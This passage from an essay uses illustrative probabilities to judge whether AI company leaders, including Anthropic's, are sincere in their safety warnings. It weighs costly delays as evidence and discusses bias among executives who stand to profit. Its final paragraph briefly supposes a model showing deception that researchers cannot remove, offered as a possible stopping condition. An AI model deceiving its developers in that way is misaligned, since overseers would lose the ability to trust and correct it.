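Continuing to build AI is still weak evidence that a leader's warnings are insincere. Suppose that a leader who believed the warnings would keep building 80% of the time, having accepted one of the usual justifications, and that a leader who didn't believe them would keep building 99% of the time. An observer who initially thought belief and disbelief equally likely should lower the probability of sincerity from 50% to about 45% after seeing the leader keep building.

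Precautions that require a sacrifice can move the estimate further. If a sincere leader had a 50% chance of ordering a delay like Anthropic's and an insincere one had a 20% chance, the delay would raise the observer's estimate that the leader is sincere from 45% to about 67%. These numbers are illustrative, and someone who thought the delay was good publicity would put the two chances closer together. The delay also gave Anthropic time to protect its models from theft, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway.

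What a company gives up for its precautions is better evidence of its leaders' sincerity than how much those precautions reduce the danger. Critics who call the precautions inadequate are usually talking about the danger. A six-week delay that postpones dangerous AI by three days is poor protection, but if the company gave up a large part of its lead to make it, the delay would still be evidence that its leaders meant what they said. A measure that made everyone much safer but required no sacrifice from the company would show very little about its leaders' beliefs.

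Executives can also be sincere but biased. People who stand to become very rich by building AI have a strong motive to believe that the benefits are worth the risk or that their rivals would be worse. They may examine those arguments less carefully than they would a reason to stop. Outsiders therefore have to judge the arguments for themselves, even if they trust the people making them.

Amodei's promise to stop would be more informative if he said in advance what evidence would make him stop, such as a particular kind of deception that Anthropic's researchers couldn't remove from a model. If that evidence appeared and the company carried on, people would have much better grounds than they do now for calling the warnings insincere.
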